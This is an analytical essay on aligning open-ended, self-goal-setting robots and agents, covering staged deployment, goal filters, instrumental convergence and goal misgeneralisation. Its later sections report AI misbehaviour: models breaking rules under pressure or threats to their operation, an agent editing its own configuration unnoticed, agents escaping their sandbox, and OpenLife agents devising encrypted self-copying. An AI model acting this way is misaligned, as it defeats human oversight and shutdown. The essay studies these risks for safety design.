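| Stage | Who is in charge | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| System alignment | Developers | They make the robot reliable, test it, and match its appearance to its abilities |
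| Context alignment | A group of experts on the setting | They list what could go wrong there and decide whether the robot may be used |
| Normative alignment | An organisation such as a museum or hospital | It widens the robot's area of work step by step and phases out unwanted behaviour |
| Individual alignment | Private users, with outside oversight | The robot learns in the home within the limits set at the previous stage |

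The experts at the second stage can refuse permission, require changes to the surroundings, or send the robot back to its developers. The third stage produces an "authorized envelope", the range of behaviour the robot may learn once it reaches a home. The researchers model the rules for the home on those for pets, which let anyone keep a hamster but require a licence for some exotic animals. Insurance would cover harm from malfunctions, and a monitoring team could remove a faulty robot.

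People live safely with dogs that do not share their values because people can roughly anticipate what a dog might do from its body, training and surroundings. The same knowledge about robots would leave moral judgement with people. People have had thousands of years to learn what dogs do, so learning this about robots would take time.

### Does the new aim follow?

The four difficulties matter less for a narrow purpose than for human values in general. If one owner wants fruit sorted in one kitchen, it is clear who chooses and what they want, and the owner can tell the robot if they change their mind. Only encoding remains hard, and with few kinds of fruit it might be solvable. The argument does not show that triangular alignment is impossible for every purpose. But even a fruit-sorting robot must avoid hurting people and damaging their belongings, which involves broader human values.

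Even if full alignment is impossible, it doesn't follow that designers should stop maximising it. Carmakers can sensibly keep trying to reduce the number of crashes even though nobody can prevent them all. The conclusion depends on the other premise, that closer alignment does not guarantee acceptable behaviour. This premise would matter even if full alignment were possible but still far off.

For example, two robots each do 1,000 jobs. Robot A puts fruit in the wrong container 50 times, while robot B makes one mistake, leaving a towel on a hot hob. B does 99.9% of its jobs as the owner wanted, compared with 95% for A. B is closer to full alignment by that measure, but most people would rather have A.

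Someone who favours maximising could reply that the measure is wrong. If a misplaced pear subtracts 1 point and a fire subtracts 10,000, then A loses 50 points and B loses 10,000, so A is better aligned. The purpose framework's existing utilities could express these penalties. With harm included in the measure, maximising alignment gives the sensible ranking, which resolves much of the disagreement.

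Such a ranking identifies the best robot available, but not whether that robot is good enough to release. It also adds up harm without regard to who suffers it, so 50 points of harm spread over 50 willing buyers count the same as 50 points that all fall on one cleaner. Van Lier and colleagues are right that a designer needs to know both whether the robot is good enough and who bears the harm. But a designer can impose additional conditions on both and still make the robot as well aligned as possible. Their own procedure calls for aligning the robot "as far as reasonably possible" at every stage.

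Most of the four difficulties remain under the new aim. Somebody has to choose the experts who decide what is acceptable, and they have to weigh a burn against a loss of privacy. Somebody has to encode the authorized envelope, since it limits what the robot can learn. Values that change are easier to handle because the procedure includes revision. People can also judge particular settings one at a time, which is easier than writing down values for all of them in advance. Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the stages and what legislation would enforce them.

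The evidence from each stage is also limited, because a robot that goes on learning changes after it has been inspected, unlike a climbing frame. Even if the robot stayed the same, a museum trial could miss serious risks. After 1,000 robot-days without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per robot per day, at the usual 95% confidence level. In 10,000 homes, that would mean up to 30 serious incidents a day. This assumes that homes are no more dangerous than the museum, which has guards and closes at night. Releasing the robot to 100 homes first would lower that limit to about one incident every three days and provide evidence from homes themselves.

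## Goals outside the space the designers anticipated

A robot that keeps learning in people's homes may come up with goals that nobody considered when writing its rules. People value open-ended learning, which continues to produce new goals and skills with no fixed final task, because it finds things its designers did not foresee. But designers base a restriction on what they did foresee, whether they write a list or train a classifier on examples. The restriction is therefore likely to be least reliable for the agent's newest goals, which are the main reason for using open-ended learning.

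### How far the argument goes

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make surprise part of the definition. For them, a system is open-ended to an observer if its products are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the product of time T after watching everything up to time t. The products are novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

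E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

so an observer who stops learning at time t keeps meeting things that are harder to predict. They are learnable if watching for longer reduces the error. A television that shows random static fails the test of novelty, because a viewer who has understood that it is random has nothing left to learn.

A filter that nobody updates is like an observer who has stopped learning. However, a goal can be hard to predict without being dangerous. Nobody knows which tune a music program will write next, but we can be confident that the tune won't physically harm anyone. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a failure of alignment.

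They count a product as acceptably safe at time t if its expected harm, given what the observer has learned by then, is at most ε. In their formula for a failure, the same observer estimates that an earlier product is below this threshold and a later one is above it. That observer has a warning, whereas a filter may wrongly estimate that an unfamiliar goal is low-risk.

The argument must therefore also assume that a filter makes more mistakes as goals become less familiar. This is plausible for a model that judges whether a goal is safe, but false for a filter that accepts only 15 exact sentences, because it rejects all other sentences equally reliably. A cap on the arm's force also works the same way however unfamiliar the goal is.

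A researcher could test the premise by freezing a filter, letting an agent run for a month, and having people label a sample of each week's proposals. If the filter's recall fell from week to week, the argument would hold for that filter.

### Whether control costs creativity

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity, and leaves open whether it can be resolved. Designers of an open-ended system choose its incentives and environment, but its products emerge only after many further steps. Attempts to steer such processes in nature have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were released to solve.

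Sheth and colleagues argue that designers cannot maximise speed, novelty and safety together, because improving any two makes the third worse. They want designers to choose the balance openly for each use, with more freedom in art and games and less in robotics and medicine.

Hughes and colleagues partly deny the conflict. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, its products are not learnable for them, so the system is by definition no longer open-ended to those people. It must therefore remain understandable to people to be useful as well as safe.

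That argument is about whether people can understand what a system produces, not whether the output is acceptable. A method for making a poison may be new and easy to learn, and Hughes and colleagues themselves warn that open-ended systems could produce dangerous knowledge. A company might also profit from a system that nobody there understands.

The trade-off that Sheth and colleagues describe applies only to designs that are already as good as they can be. When Yang and colleagues gave their four-legged robot a small reward for flipped states instead of none, it flipped less and explored further. A designer should look for improvements like this before giving up novelty for safety.

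Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest that it may be desirable for agents to go beyond the incentives that produced them. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, but people use birth control and pursue art and justice. The comparison is less reassuring for a robot's owner because, unlike evolution, the owner has interests and can lose a great deal if the robot stops pursuing the purpose it was built for.

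### Activities that nobody assigned

A recent experiment helps show how much of an agent's behaviour a designer could have listed in advance. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent called Eko a body on a simulated island with platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects, but was given no task. The researchers ran 13 copies on Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 hours each and restored the island to its original state every hour. Each copy kept notes in text files. The instructions described Eko as curious and easily bored, though five more agents without that description took up a similar range of activities.

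The agents built towers, climbed, laid out mandalas and constellations with the cubes, and invented versions of bowling and basketball. One arranged the cubes as a clock face and stood where the hour hand belonged. Another accidentally threw the ring into the ocean and built a heart in its memory.

A designer who knew the six commands could have predicted stacking and throwing, but probably not the clock or the memorial. The researchers had built the island, yet they listed the activities only after watching recordings, and they needed five "other" categories in addition to 20 specific ones to label everything. Nobody tried to write a list in advance, so it is unknown whether one would have failed. Researchers could test this by giving people the island's manual, asking them to list what an agent might do, and counting how many of the recorded activities they had covered.

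A broad entry such as "Arrange cubes on the ground" would cover both the clock and the heart, but it would also cover a wall across somebody's doorway. Narrow entries could exclude the wall, but they would also exclude most of the figures the agents made.

Most of these surprises were harmless, but a surprise matters more if someone's safety depends on it not happening. Suppose a designer had put something fragile on the Spire, the island's highest point, because even the hardest throw from the ground falls short of it. Six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump also gains the speed of the jump. In one agent's notes, a gentle throw reached a height of 8.8 from the ground and 25.6 in mid-jump, well above the Spire's 20. The researchers did not know their simulator allowed this. A coding model had added the effect when it wrote the island's code.

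Trying out a few agents first would not reliably reveal such a skill. If six of 13 agents find it, a random trial of three has a 12% chance of missing all six. If only one agent finds it, the chance of missing that agent is 77%. A short trial can also miss later behavior. Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30.

In early runs without a sandbox, agents also read the source code of their world, or came across other runs and began to interact with them. A list of island activities would probably not have included either. The sandbox stopped both without anyone having to name them.

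### Repeated proposals

Even a filter that is usually right will accept an unsuitable goal if an agent proposes enough of them. In AutoRT's ordinary sample, the filter accepted 14 unsuitable tasks among 259 proposals, or 5.4%. If each proposal independently has probability p of being unsuitable and accepted, the chance of at least one among n proposals is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At AutoRT's rate, this is 67% for 20 proposals.

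Real proposals are not independent. AutoRT made about four per scene, so an error in its description of a scene could affect all four. The table compares independent proposals with an extreme case in which proposals come in batches of four, and either all four are unsuitable but accepted, or none are.

| Number of proposals | Chance of at least one miss, if independent | Chance of at least one miss, in batches of four |
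|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 5% |
| 20 | 67% | 24% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 75% |

The expected miss rate is the same in both cases, about one in every 20 proposals. Batches make it less likely that any misses occur, but when they do, more occur together.

The 67% is not the probability of an accident, because "unsuitable" includes tasks that the robot could not do, and human operators caught all 14 misses. An autotelic agent without operators would also be more likely to repeat a miss. The agent is often still improving at a goal that has just been wrongly accepted, so if it selects goals by learning progress, it will keep practising that goal.

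A better filter helps, but it must be more accurate as the number of proposals grows. To keep the chance of any miss below 5% over 1,000 independent proposals, its miss rate would have to fall from about one in 19 to about one in 20,000.

### Rejecting whatever is not on the list

A list of permitted goals avoids this problem if the filter accepts only exact matches. The filter will reject "heat the towel" every time, even if the agent proposes it 20,000 times. The problem returns if a language model decides whether a proposal is close enough to something on the list, because the model may accept "warm the cloth" as a version of "heat the plate".

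An agent limited to goals its designers anticipated eventually runs out of new ones to learn. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent trained on simulated tasks with 25 billion variants. Its behaviour stopped becoming more novel after about a month of training, partly because the tasks were not rich enough and partly because its neural network was too small. They expect the same of POET, which evolves obstacle courses and trains agents to cross them, once an agent can cross every course that the format can describe. A robot with 15 goals would run out much sooner, although this would not matter to an owner who wants only those 15.

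Blocking a goal can also block others that depend on it. Of the eight Eko agents that reached the top of the Spire, five used the rock as a step and three stacked cubes. If the list of permitted goals had covered only cubes, those five would have lost the route they found. They might have learned to stack cubes instead, but other environments may have only one route.

One Eko agent, Agent 12, restricted its own goals by mistake. It wrongly recorded that jumping was useless for climbing, and added a note not to waste time on it. It never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours, or in the tests afterwards, but it still produced a new figure on the ground almost every hour, including a butterfly and a sailboat. A restriction can therefore rule out an entire kind of skill while leaving an agent plenty to do, and an observer who sees only the variety of figures might not notice the loss.

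### When the concepts change

A rule can also stop working because the agent's model of the world no longer matches the one the rule assumes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists and what states those things can be in. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers specified through the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal refers to something the new model may not contain.

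De Blanc proposes translating new states into old ones. A function φ maps each new state to probabilities over old states, and the new state's value is the expected value of U under those probabilities, where U gives the value of each old state. He also defines a translation from old states to new ones, and searches for the pair of translations that lets each model best predict what happens in the other. He measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

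He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four places, then learns that it has five. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best translation from ten attempts matched the ends correctly, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end:

| New place | Old place it translates to |
|---|---|
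| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The method would do worse with a prohibition. Suppose the rule was to stay off old place 3 because the floor there is wet. The translation puts the full penalty on new place 4 and about half of it on new place 3. If the wet floor is at new place 3, the agent will prefer it to new place 4, which is dry. The method cannot correct this, because it uses only the structure of the two models, and neither model represents the water.

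De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. It also translates the agent's own goals, whereas a separate filter keeps its old concepts and receives goals stated in new ones. For example, a filter that rejects "heat the towel" may let through "put the towel beside the hob" once the kitchen robot learns to describe its actions by position.

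Designers can instead state limits in terms of sensor readings, which keep their meaning as long as the sensors stay the same. For example, a cap on the measured force at a joint still applies no matter how the robot's classification of objects changes. But a sensor reading is only a proxy for what people care about. De Blanc objects to defining an agent's whole goal this way, because the agent may manipulate the signal instead of improving the world.

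Another option is to keep asking people for feedback during training. The owner of the corridor could look at the five places and point to the wet one. Feedback can also correct a wrong cue, such as the colour of the floor in DoDont. However, the agent has to present its new concepts in a form the owner can recognise. A robot whose skills are codes would have to show the behaviour itself.

Fresh answers can drift as well. Sheth and colleagues warn that people's values may adapt to what machines produce. An owner who gets used to a robot opening private drawers may stop marking it as wrong. Keeping the owner's early answers and asking some of the same questions again would at least reveal the change, so that the owner could decide whether they had thought it through.

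### More proposals than people can read

Human feedback is also scarce. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that relying on it throughout an open-ended search can be impractically expensive. According to Sheth and colleagues, FunSearch, a system in which a language model evolves programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. A person who spent ten seconds on each iteration would need almost 2,800 hours, or about 69 working weeks, to look at them all.

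Slow changes are easy to overlook too. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that set up a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People did not notice the resulting change in its behaviour until two weeks later.

More reviewers would make it easier to handle a large number of items, but would help less with items that are hard to judge. A person can judge "heat the towel" at a glance, but may need an hour to understand a program that no one has seen before. Hughes and colleagues suggest designing systems that explain what they produce, or even have teaching people as their goal, and that draw attention to unexpected results.

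It makes sense for people to review the least familiar goals first. Suppose a robot's filter accepts 1,000 proposed goals a week, 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar, and its owner can read 50. If 0.5% of the familiar goals and 20% of the unfamiliar ones are unsuitable, the filter accepts an average of 24.5 unsuitable goals a week. The owner would catch about one of them by reading 50 goals at random, and about ten by reading 50 of the unfamiliar ones.

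This works only if the system can tell which proposals are unfamiliar in a way that matters. "Move the tray" looks familiar even when the tray holds a knife for the first time, so a system that scored proposals by their wording would never send this one to the owner.

Sheth and colleagues propose layers of oversight, in which lightweight monitors check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones. They also propose overseers that learn alongside the agent and may themselves be open-ended. They offer both ideas as research directions and do not test them.

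An overseer that improves could keep a filter from falling behind, but it may become more confident in its mistakes if it learns from its own verdicts. If it learns from people's verdicts instead, it can apply a few of them to many similar proposals, but it has the least evidence when a goal resembles nothing people have judged. The filter would still have to reject those goals or hold them for a person to judge.

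### Widening the space in stages

A designer can reduce the number of such cases by letting the goal space grow slowly. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe and limiting how much each new product may differ from the last. These limits would govern which goals the agent can set, unlike the stages that van Lier and colleagues propose for introducing robots into society.

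The size of a stage depends on what the designer adds, so human review can keep up with new objects but not with new constructions. For the robot with 50 objects, four verbs and the construction "put the A on the B", one more object adds four simple goals and 100 new pairs. A person could review these 104 goals in about 17 minutes, at ten seconds each. Adding the construction "put the A on the B beside the C" instead would create 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600 goals, which would take about 327 hours to review at the same rate.

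Staying close to known behaviour is safe only if the measure of closeness reflects danger. "Heat the towel" differs from "heat the plate" by one word, but a towel can catch fire. A series of small steps can also lead to a dangerous goal. If the owner keeps approving stacks one block taller than the last, the tower will eventually be tall enough to hurt somebody when it falls. A fixed limit on height would prevent this, whereas a limit on the size of each step would only delay it.

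New stages can start in simulation. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training in a rough simulator and testing in a more accurate one that stands in for the real world. Errors in either simulator could hide a danger or lead the agent to learn a skill that fails in reality. The mid-jump throw shows that even the people who build a simulator may not know everything an agent can do in it.

They also propose a benchmark for "selective discovery", finding good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. The search algorithm would receive a list of desirable kinds of solution and a list of undesirable ones, and would have to master the first without finding good examples of the second. Because the algorithm receives both lists, the benchmark tests only for dangers that somebody has foreseen. To test for unforeseen ones, researchers could withhold part of the undesirable list and count how often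 the algorithm finds the withheld kinds of solution, with and without staged widening.

Replacing the agent's language model can widen the goal space even if nobody changes the rules. Cloos and colleagues ran Eko with two other models, each in its own coding assistant, with five agents per model. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi K2.6 agent recorded laying out a pattern on the ground. The assistants differed as well as the models, but the amount of play also varied between models in the same assistant. Over ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each of four signs of play, as judged by another language model. A list based on months of watching the weaker model could be out of date as soon as the model is upgraded, so the designer should treat an upgrade as a new stage and return to a narrower goal space until people have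 reviewed what the new model proposes.

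## Unacceptable means to permitted goals

Reviewing an agent's goals does not settle how the agent will pursue them, even if the designer widens the goal space slowly. Any reviewer would approve the goal "keep the kitchen clean" for a household robot, but how the robot behaves depends on how it measures success and what it is able to do.

Suppose the robot scores one point for each hour in which its camera detects no dirt. The family makes a mess in the kitchen at 8 am, 1 pm, 7 pm and midnight, and the robot needs an hour to clean up each one. The owner switches the robot off from 10 pm to 6 am, so the midnight mess stays until 7 am and the kitchen is clean for 14 hours a day. If the robot stayed on all night, the kitchen would be clean for 20 hours.

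### Sub-goals that many goals share

Those six extra points give the robot a reason to avoid the off switch, although nobody gave it the goal of staying on. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have such tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a chess-playing robot. It can't play chess while it is off, so it will act to stay on. More energy and computing time would help it play, so it will try to get them. It will also protect its goal, because a later version with a different goal might not play chess.

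An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal for what it leads to. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used the name "instrumental convergence thesis" for the claim that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

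How strong a reason an agent has to preserve itself depends on the scope of its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a robot fetching coffee needs to survive only until the coffee arrives, whereas broader goals create larger and longer-lasting sub-goals. The goal "keep the kitchen clean" has no end point, but if the goal were "have the kitchen clean at 9 am", the robot could spend the night switched off and still succeed.

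A modest goal does not remove the problem entirely. Bostrom notes that an agent asked to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check its count, as long as it lost nothing by doing so. Similarly, suppose a robot must clean a kitchen by 9 am each day. If ordinary cleaning succeeds on 99% of mornings and keeping people out succeeds on all of them, a robot that maximises its chance of success will keep people out. If each success earns one point, a penalty of just over 0.01 points for each day it keeps people out would make it choose ordinary cleaning instead.

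### Useful is not the same as pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the thesis conflates two claims. Power may help agents with many goals, but it does not follow that they will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent with several values may likewise reject a useful sub-goal. The kitchen robot has only one source of points, so having several values would protect the family only if training has also given the robot another value that conflicts with keeping people out.

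Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which needs much more support than the claim that they tend to seek some power. His objection does not address smaller harms, such as a robot keeping a family out of its kitchen but doing nothing outside that room.

Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He represents ignorance about an agent's final goal by assigning it a goal at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. Being switched off leads to one of them, and staying on lets the agent choose between the other two. The outcome it ranks highest is one of those two with probability 2/3, so the agent would prefer to stay on under most random goals.

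But Tarsney also proves that it is not always possible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, whether a bigger battery or a key to the supply cupboard gives a robot more power depends on what it is trying to do. He concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

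General predictions about sub-goals are more useful for an agent that invents its goals than for a robot with one fixed goal. The robot's designer can calculate which sub-goals are worth pursuing, as with the six extra points, while the agent's designer is closer to the ignorance that Tarsney models. The agent can also adopt a sub-goal as a goal in its own right. "Stay charged", for example, would pass almost any filter, and once it has its own test and reward, the agent can keep pursuing it after the original goal is gone.

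The agent does need some way to detect and influence whether it stays on. An agent that states its goals in ordinary language could state one about its power supply, but GANGSTR could not, because its goals consist of 30 facts about blocks.

### The nearest route that a rule omits

If a robot shut the family out of the kitchen, its owner would forbid it to do so again. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a likely result in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. If a designer penalizes the option an agent ranks highest, the agent may then choose the most similar option that the penalty does not cover.

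| What the robot does | Clean hours a day |
|---|---|
| Keeps the family out | 24 |
| Lets the family in but hides the food | 22 |
| Cleans up after each mess and stays on all night | 20 |
| Cleans up after each mess and is off at night | 14 |

The owner wants the last option, but if the robot always picks the option with the highest score, the owner has to ban three others first. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the AI was attempting the forbidden behaviour because that behaviour scored well. A ban does not change the scoring, and close variants usually score well too. A robot that searches only a few options might never find the top two, so rules that work for a weak robot can fail when the owner upgrades it.

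Changing the score can replace several bans but can also create a new problem. If a robot got a point for each mess it cleaned up, it would no longer gain by keeping people out of the kitchen, but it would have a reason to make messes. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers an alternative, in which the AI learns from the corrections. If the robot inferred from the first ban that the family must be able to use its kitchen, it would also have a reason not to hide the food.

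### A different goal from the one stated

In both cases so far, the robot pursues exactly what its test measures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a different failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training and safety tests but different behaviour in use. This can happen even if the designer specified the goal perfectly.

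Thorstad cites two cases from simple simulated environments. An agent trained to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop trees as quickly as possible where there were many, then deforested new places where they were scarcer.

A kitchen robot could make the same kind of mistake if every clean kitchen in its training had bare worktops. It might learn to clear worktops and, in a new home, throw out dough that somebody had left to rise.

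In agents that reward themselves, this mistake can arise in the policy or in the goal-achievement function. If only the policy has learned to clear worktops, the goal-achievement function gives no reward for throwing out the dough, and practice can correct the mistake. But if the goal-achievement function has learned to check for bare worktops, throwing out the dough earns full reward and practice makes it more likely. DoDont's classifier failed in the second way when it learned the colour of the floor.

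The three problems need different remedies:

| Problem | What the kitchen robot does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sub-goal | Avoids the off switch at night | A goal that staying on does not serve, such as a 9 am deadline |
| Nearest unblocked strategy | Hides the food after a ban on keeping people out | A better score, or learning the reason for the ban |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Throws out the dough | Training in kitchens that are clean but not bare |

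Thorstad expects misgeneralisation to become rarer and narrower as systems train on a wider range of situations. He notes that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave good moral reasons. Experiments that put language models in charge of a task check whether they also act on such reasons.

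### Language-model agents under conflicting demands

In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "toxic proactivity" to describe an agent breaking ethical constraints to remain useful. They tested ten models in 16 simulated dilemmas about coding, cybersecurity, finance and healthcare. The pressure came from loyalty to a user's interests in half of the dilemmas, and from a threat to the agent's continued operation in the other half. Each model attempted each dilemma 25 times. It could choose among three acceptable and three unacceptable actions, and one of each kind ended the run.

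Depending on the model, 22% to 98% of runs ended with the unacceptable action, and the rate was above 65% for eight of the ten models. Choosing between the two endings at random would give a rate of 50%. The average was 75% in the loyalty dilemmas and 73% in the dilemmas about continued operation, so the models did not need to be threatened to take the unacceptable action.

These rates do not estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work. A language model wrote the dilemmas and rewrote them until the conflict was sharp enough, and the researchers chose the main settings to bring out as many violations as possible. Further tests show how much the settings matter:

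| Setting | Runs ending in a violation |
|---|---|
| Main settings | 70.3% |
| Lower stakes | 88.2% |
| Only minor warnings after a violation | 98.7% |
| Outright rejection of violations | 64.1% |
| Goal implied instead of stated | 44.2% |
| Agent told that it is responsible for the outcome | 57.6% |
| User responsible for the outcome | 76.9% |

More capable models did not consistently do better. The GPT-5 models did much better than the rest, but within the Qwen family, greater size and more reasoning changed the kind of violation without effectively reducing the total number. Reasoning models took fewer preparatory steps than their standard versions and broke the rule directly in about 80% of runs.

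*Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) studies what happens when an agent discovers during a task that it cannot succeed within the rules. In one travel-planning example, the user urgently needs to reach Tokyo by 9 am, the rules forbid flying, and the fastest train arrives five hours late. The correct response is to explain that the trip is impossible. Other tasks involve websites, software tools and a medical scenario. The table gives the average share of constraints each model satisfied and the relative loss calculated from those figures.

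| Model | Low pressure | High pressure | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 28% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 23% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that advanced models are more prone to break rules under pressure because they are better at justifying it. Their figures support this only weakly. The rate of following constraints fell by the most percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but both still followed more constraints under pressure than the other three models. GPT-4o's relative drop was about the same as the smallest model's. The travel benchmark's constraints also include not repeating a restaurant, so a poor planner can score badly without knowingly breaking a rule. All five models are now old, and newer ones might behave differently.

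GPT-4o also gave Thorstad the right answer about tumours. The stakes of a ban on flying are much lower than those of mass harm, so the result does not refute him. But as in the household simulations, a model's good answer to a direct question is weak evidence of what it will do during a task.

### What carries over to self-set goals

The agents in both experiments had to finish a task that somebody else had set. An autotelic agent can often choose another goal instead. Jiang and colleagues' model of pressure helps to show why this matters. An agent compares actions by a loss,

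L(a) = P · p(a) + λ · v(a),

where P is the pressure, p(a) is the estimated chance that action a fails to reach the goal, λ is the penalty for breaking a rule, and v(a) is 1 if the action breaks one and 0 otherwise. If refusing is certain to fail and breaking the rule fails 20% of the time, the losses are P and 0.2P + λ. Breaking the rule has the lower loss once 0.8P is greater than λ. An agent that can switch to a goal it is sure to reach within the rules has an option with a loss of 0, however high P is.

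Switching goals helps less if the agent learns from its violations. An agent that selects goals by learning progress soon drops one that a rule makes impossible. But if it breaks the rule once and its test records a success, the same selection method leads it to practice that goal again.

Self-set goals could be vaguer than assigned ones, which might reduce violations. Wang and colleagues found fewer violations when the goal was only implied. But many autotelic agents need measurable goals to reward themselves, and an agent that writes its own goals could write an urgent one. Researchers could test how self-set goals affect violations by giving the same dilemmas to three groups of agents: one with assigned goals, one with goals the agents chose but could not drop, and one with goals they could drop at any time.

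### Judging the whole run

Judging everything an agent does on the way to a goal, as in HaSD's preferences over whole trajectories, can catch unacceptable means that a test of the outcome misses. Wang and colleagues' main measure counts only how a run ended, so they needed the full record to identify runs in which an agent took a preparatory step towards a violation but never completed it.

However, a judge can penalise only what it sees. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that negative feedback on power-seeking may inadvertently reward seeking power discreetly or where nobody is monitoring closely. An owner who judges the robot only on video from a single camera in the kitchen would teach it little about how to behave in the hall.

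People don't have time to read every goal that agents set, and the full record of a run is much longer than its goals. In OpenLife, a project that lets language-model agents choose their own activities, six agents produced about 70,000 model responses in roughly 11 weeks.

### Limiting resources and permissions

A designer can instead leave the goals open and restrict what the agent knows and can do. Bengio and colleagues suggest narrowing an AI system's knowledge, reducing the scope of its actions, shortening the period over which it can plan, and having a separate trustworthy system check its actions. If the kitchen robot plans only as far as 10 pm, it will not count the six points it could gain by staying on all night. A spending cap of £10 a week limits what it can waste on supplies, whatever goal it sets. Neither limit stops it from leaving the floor wet, because that requires only water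 and a mop.

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) come close to a pure test of this approach in *OpenLife*. They gave six agents, running on models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Gemma families, memory, internet access and a budget, but did not direct their daily activities. The agents wrote essays, built websites and composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Each model call used some of the agent's budget, and an agent that ran out would stop. People metered the resources, monitored behaviour and could halt any agent.

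The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, but none earned enough to keep going, so the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. Total activity then fell, but the share that the agents started themselves stayed high. A budget can therefore limit how much an agent does while leaving it free to choose what to do. The agents' first independent income was $5 for a book of essays.

Masumori and colleagues saw no harmful escalation, resource capture or attempts to bypass containment in about 12 weeks. They say this does not guarantee safety. Even if all six agents had run from the start, the record would cover only about 500 agent-days. At the usual 95% confidence level, that is compatible with a true rate as high as one serious incident every 170 agent-days. The limits also did not prevent carelessness. One agent ran a command with an access key from an unsolicited email before checking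 who had sent the email.

The agents did come to share a concern with staying in operation. They devised a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere once the group had confirmed that its host was dead. This is weak evidence for Omohundro's drives, because the researchers had organised the agents around their own persistence and removed a standard instruction against self-preservation. The procedure does show that a designer who relies on being able to halt an agent must also control where copies of it can run.

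A tight budget may also make other rules harder to keep. In Jiang and colleagues' model, pressure rises with the ratio of remaining work to remaining resources. A robot with 30 minutes of cleaning left and an hour of battery has a ratio of 0.5. With 15 minutes of battery, the ratio is 2. They describe their equations as conceptual, and their main results do not isolate the effect of a small budget, so the model should not be used to make exact predictions. Still, a designer who cuts a budget should check that the agent can complete its permitted goals with what remains, or can abandon them without a penalty.

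Omohundro doubts that any barrier will contain a very capable system, because the system will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. His argument applies most strongly to barriers that the agent can influence and would gain by removing. This is a reason to place the off switch and the spending cap outside the robot's control, and to set goals that the robot can reach without disabling the switch or exceeding the cap.

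### Holding the value behind a rule

Thorstad's reason for not robbing a bank also applies to burglary and fraud, without a separate rule for each. Similarly, a robot that valued the family's use of the kitchen would have a reason to reject both top options in the table, including the one the owner had not yet forbidden. This would address the cause of the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

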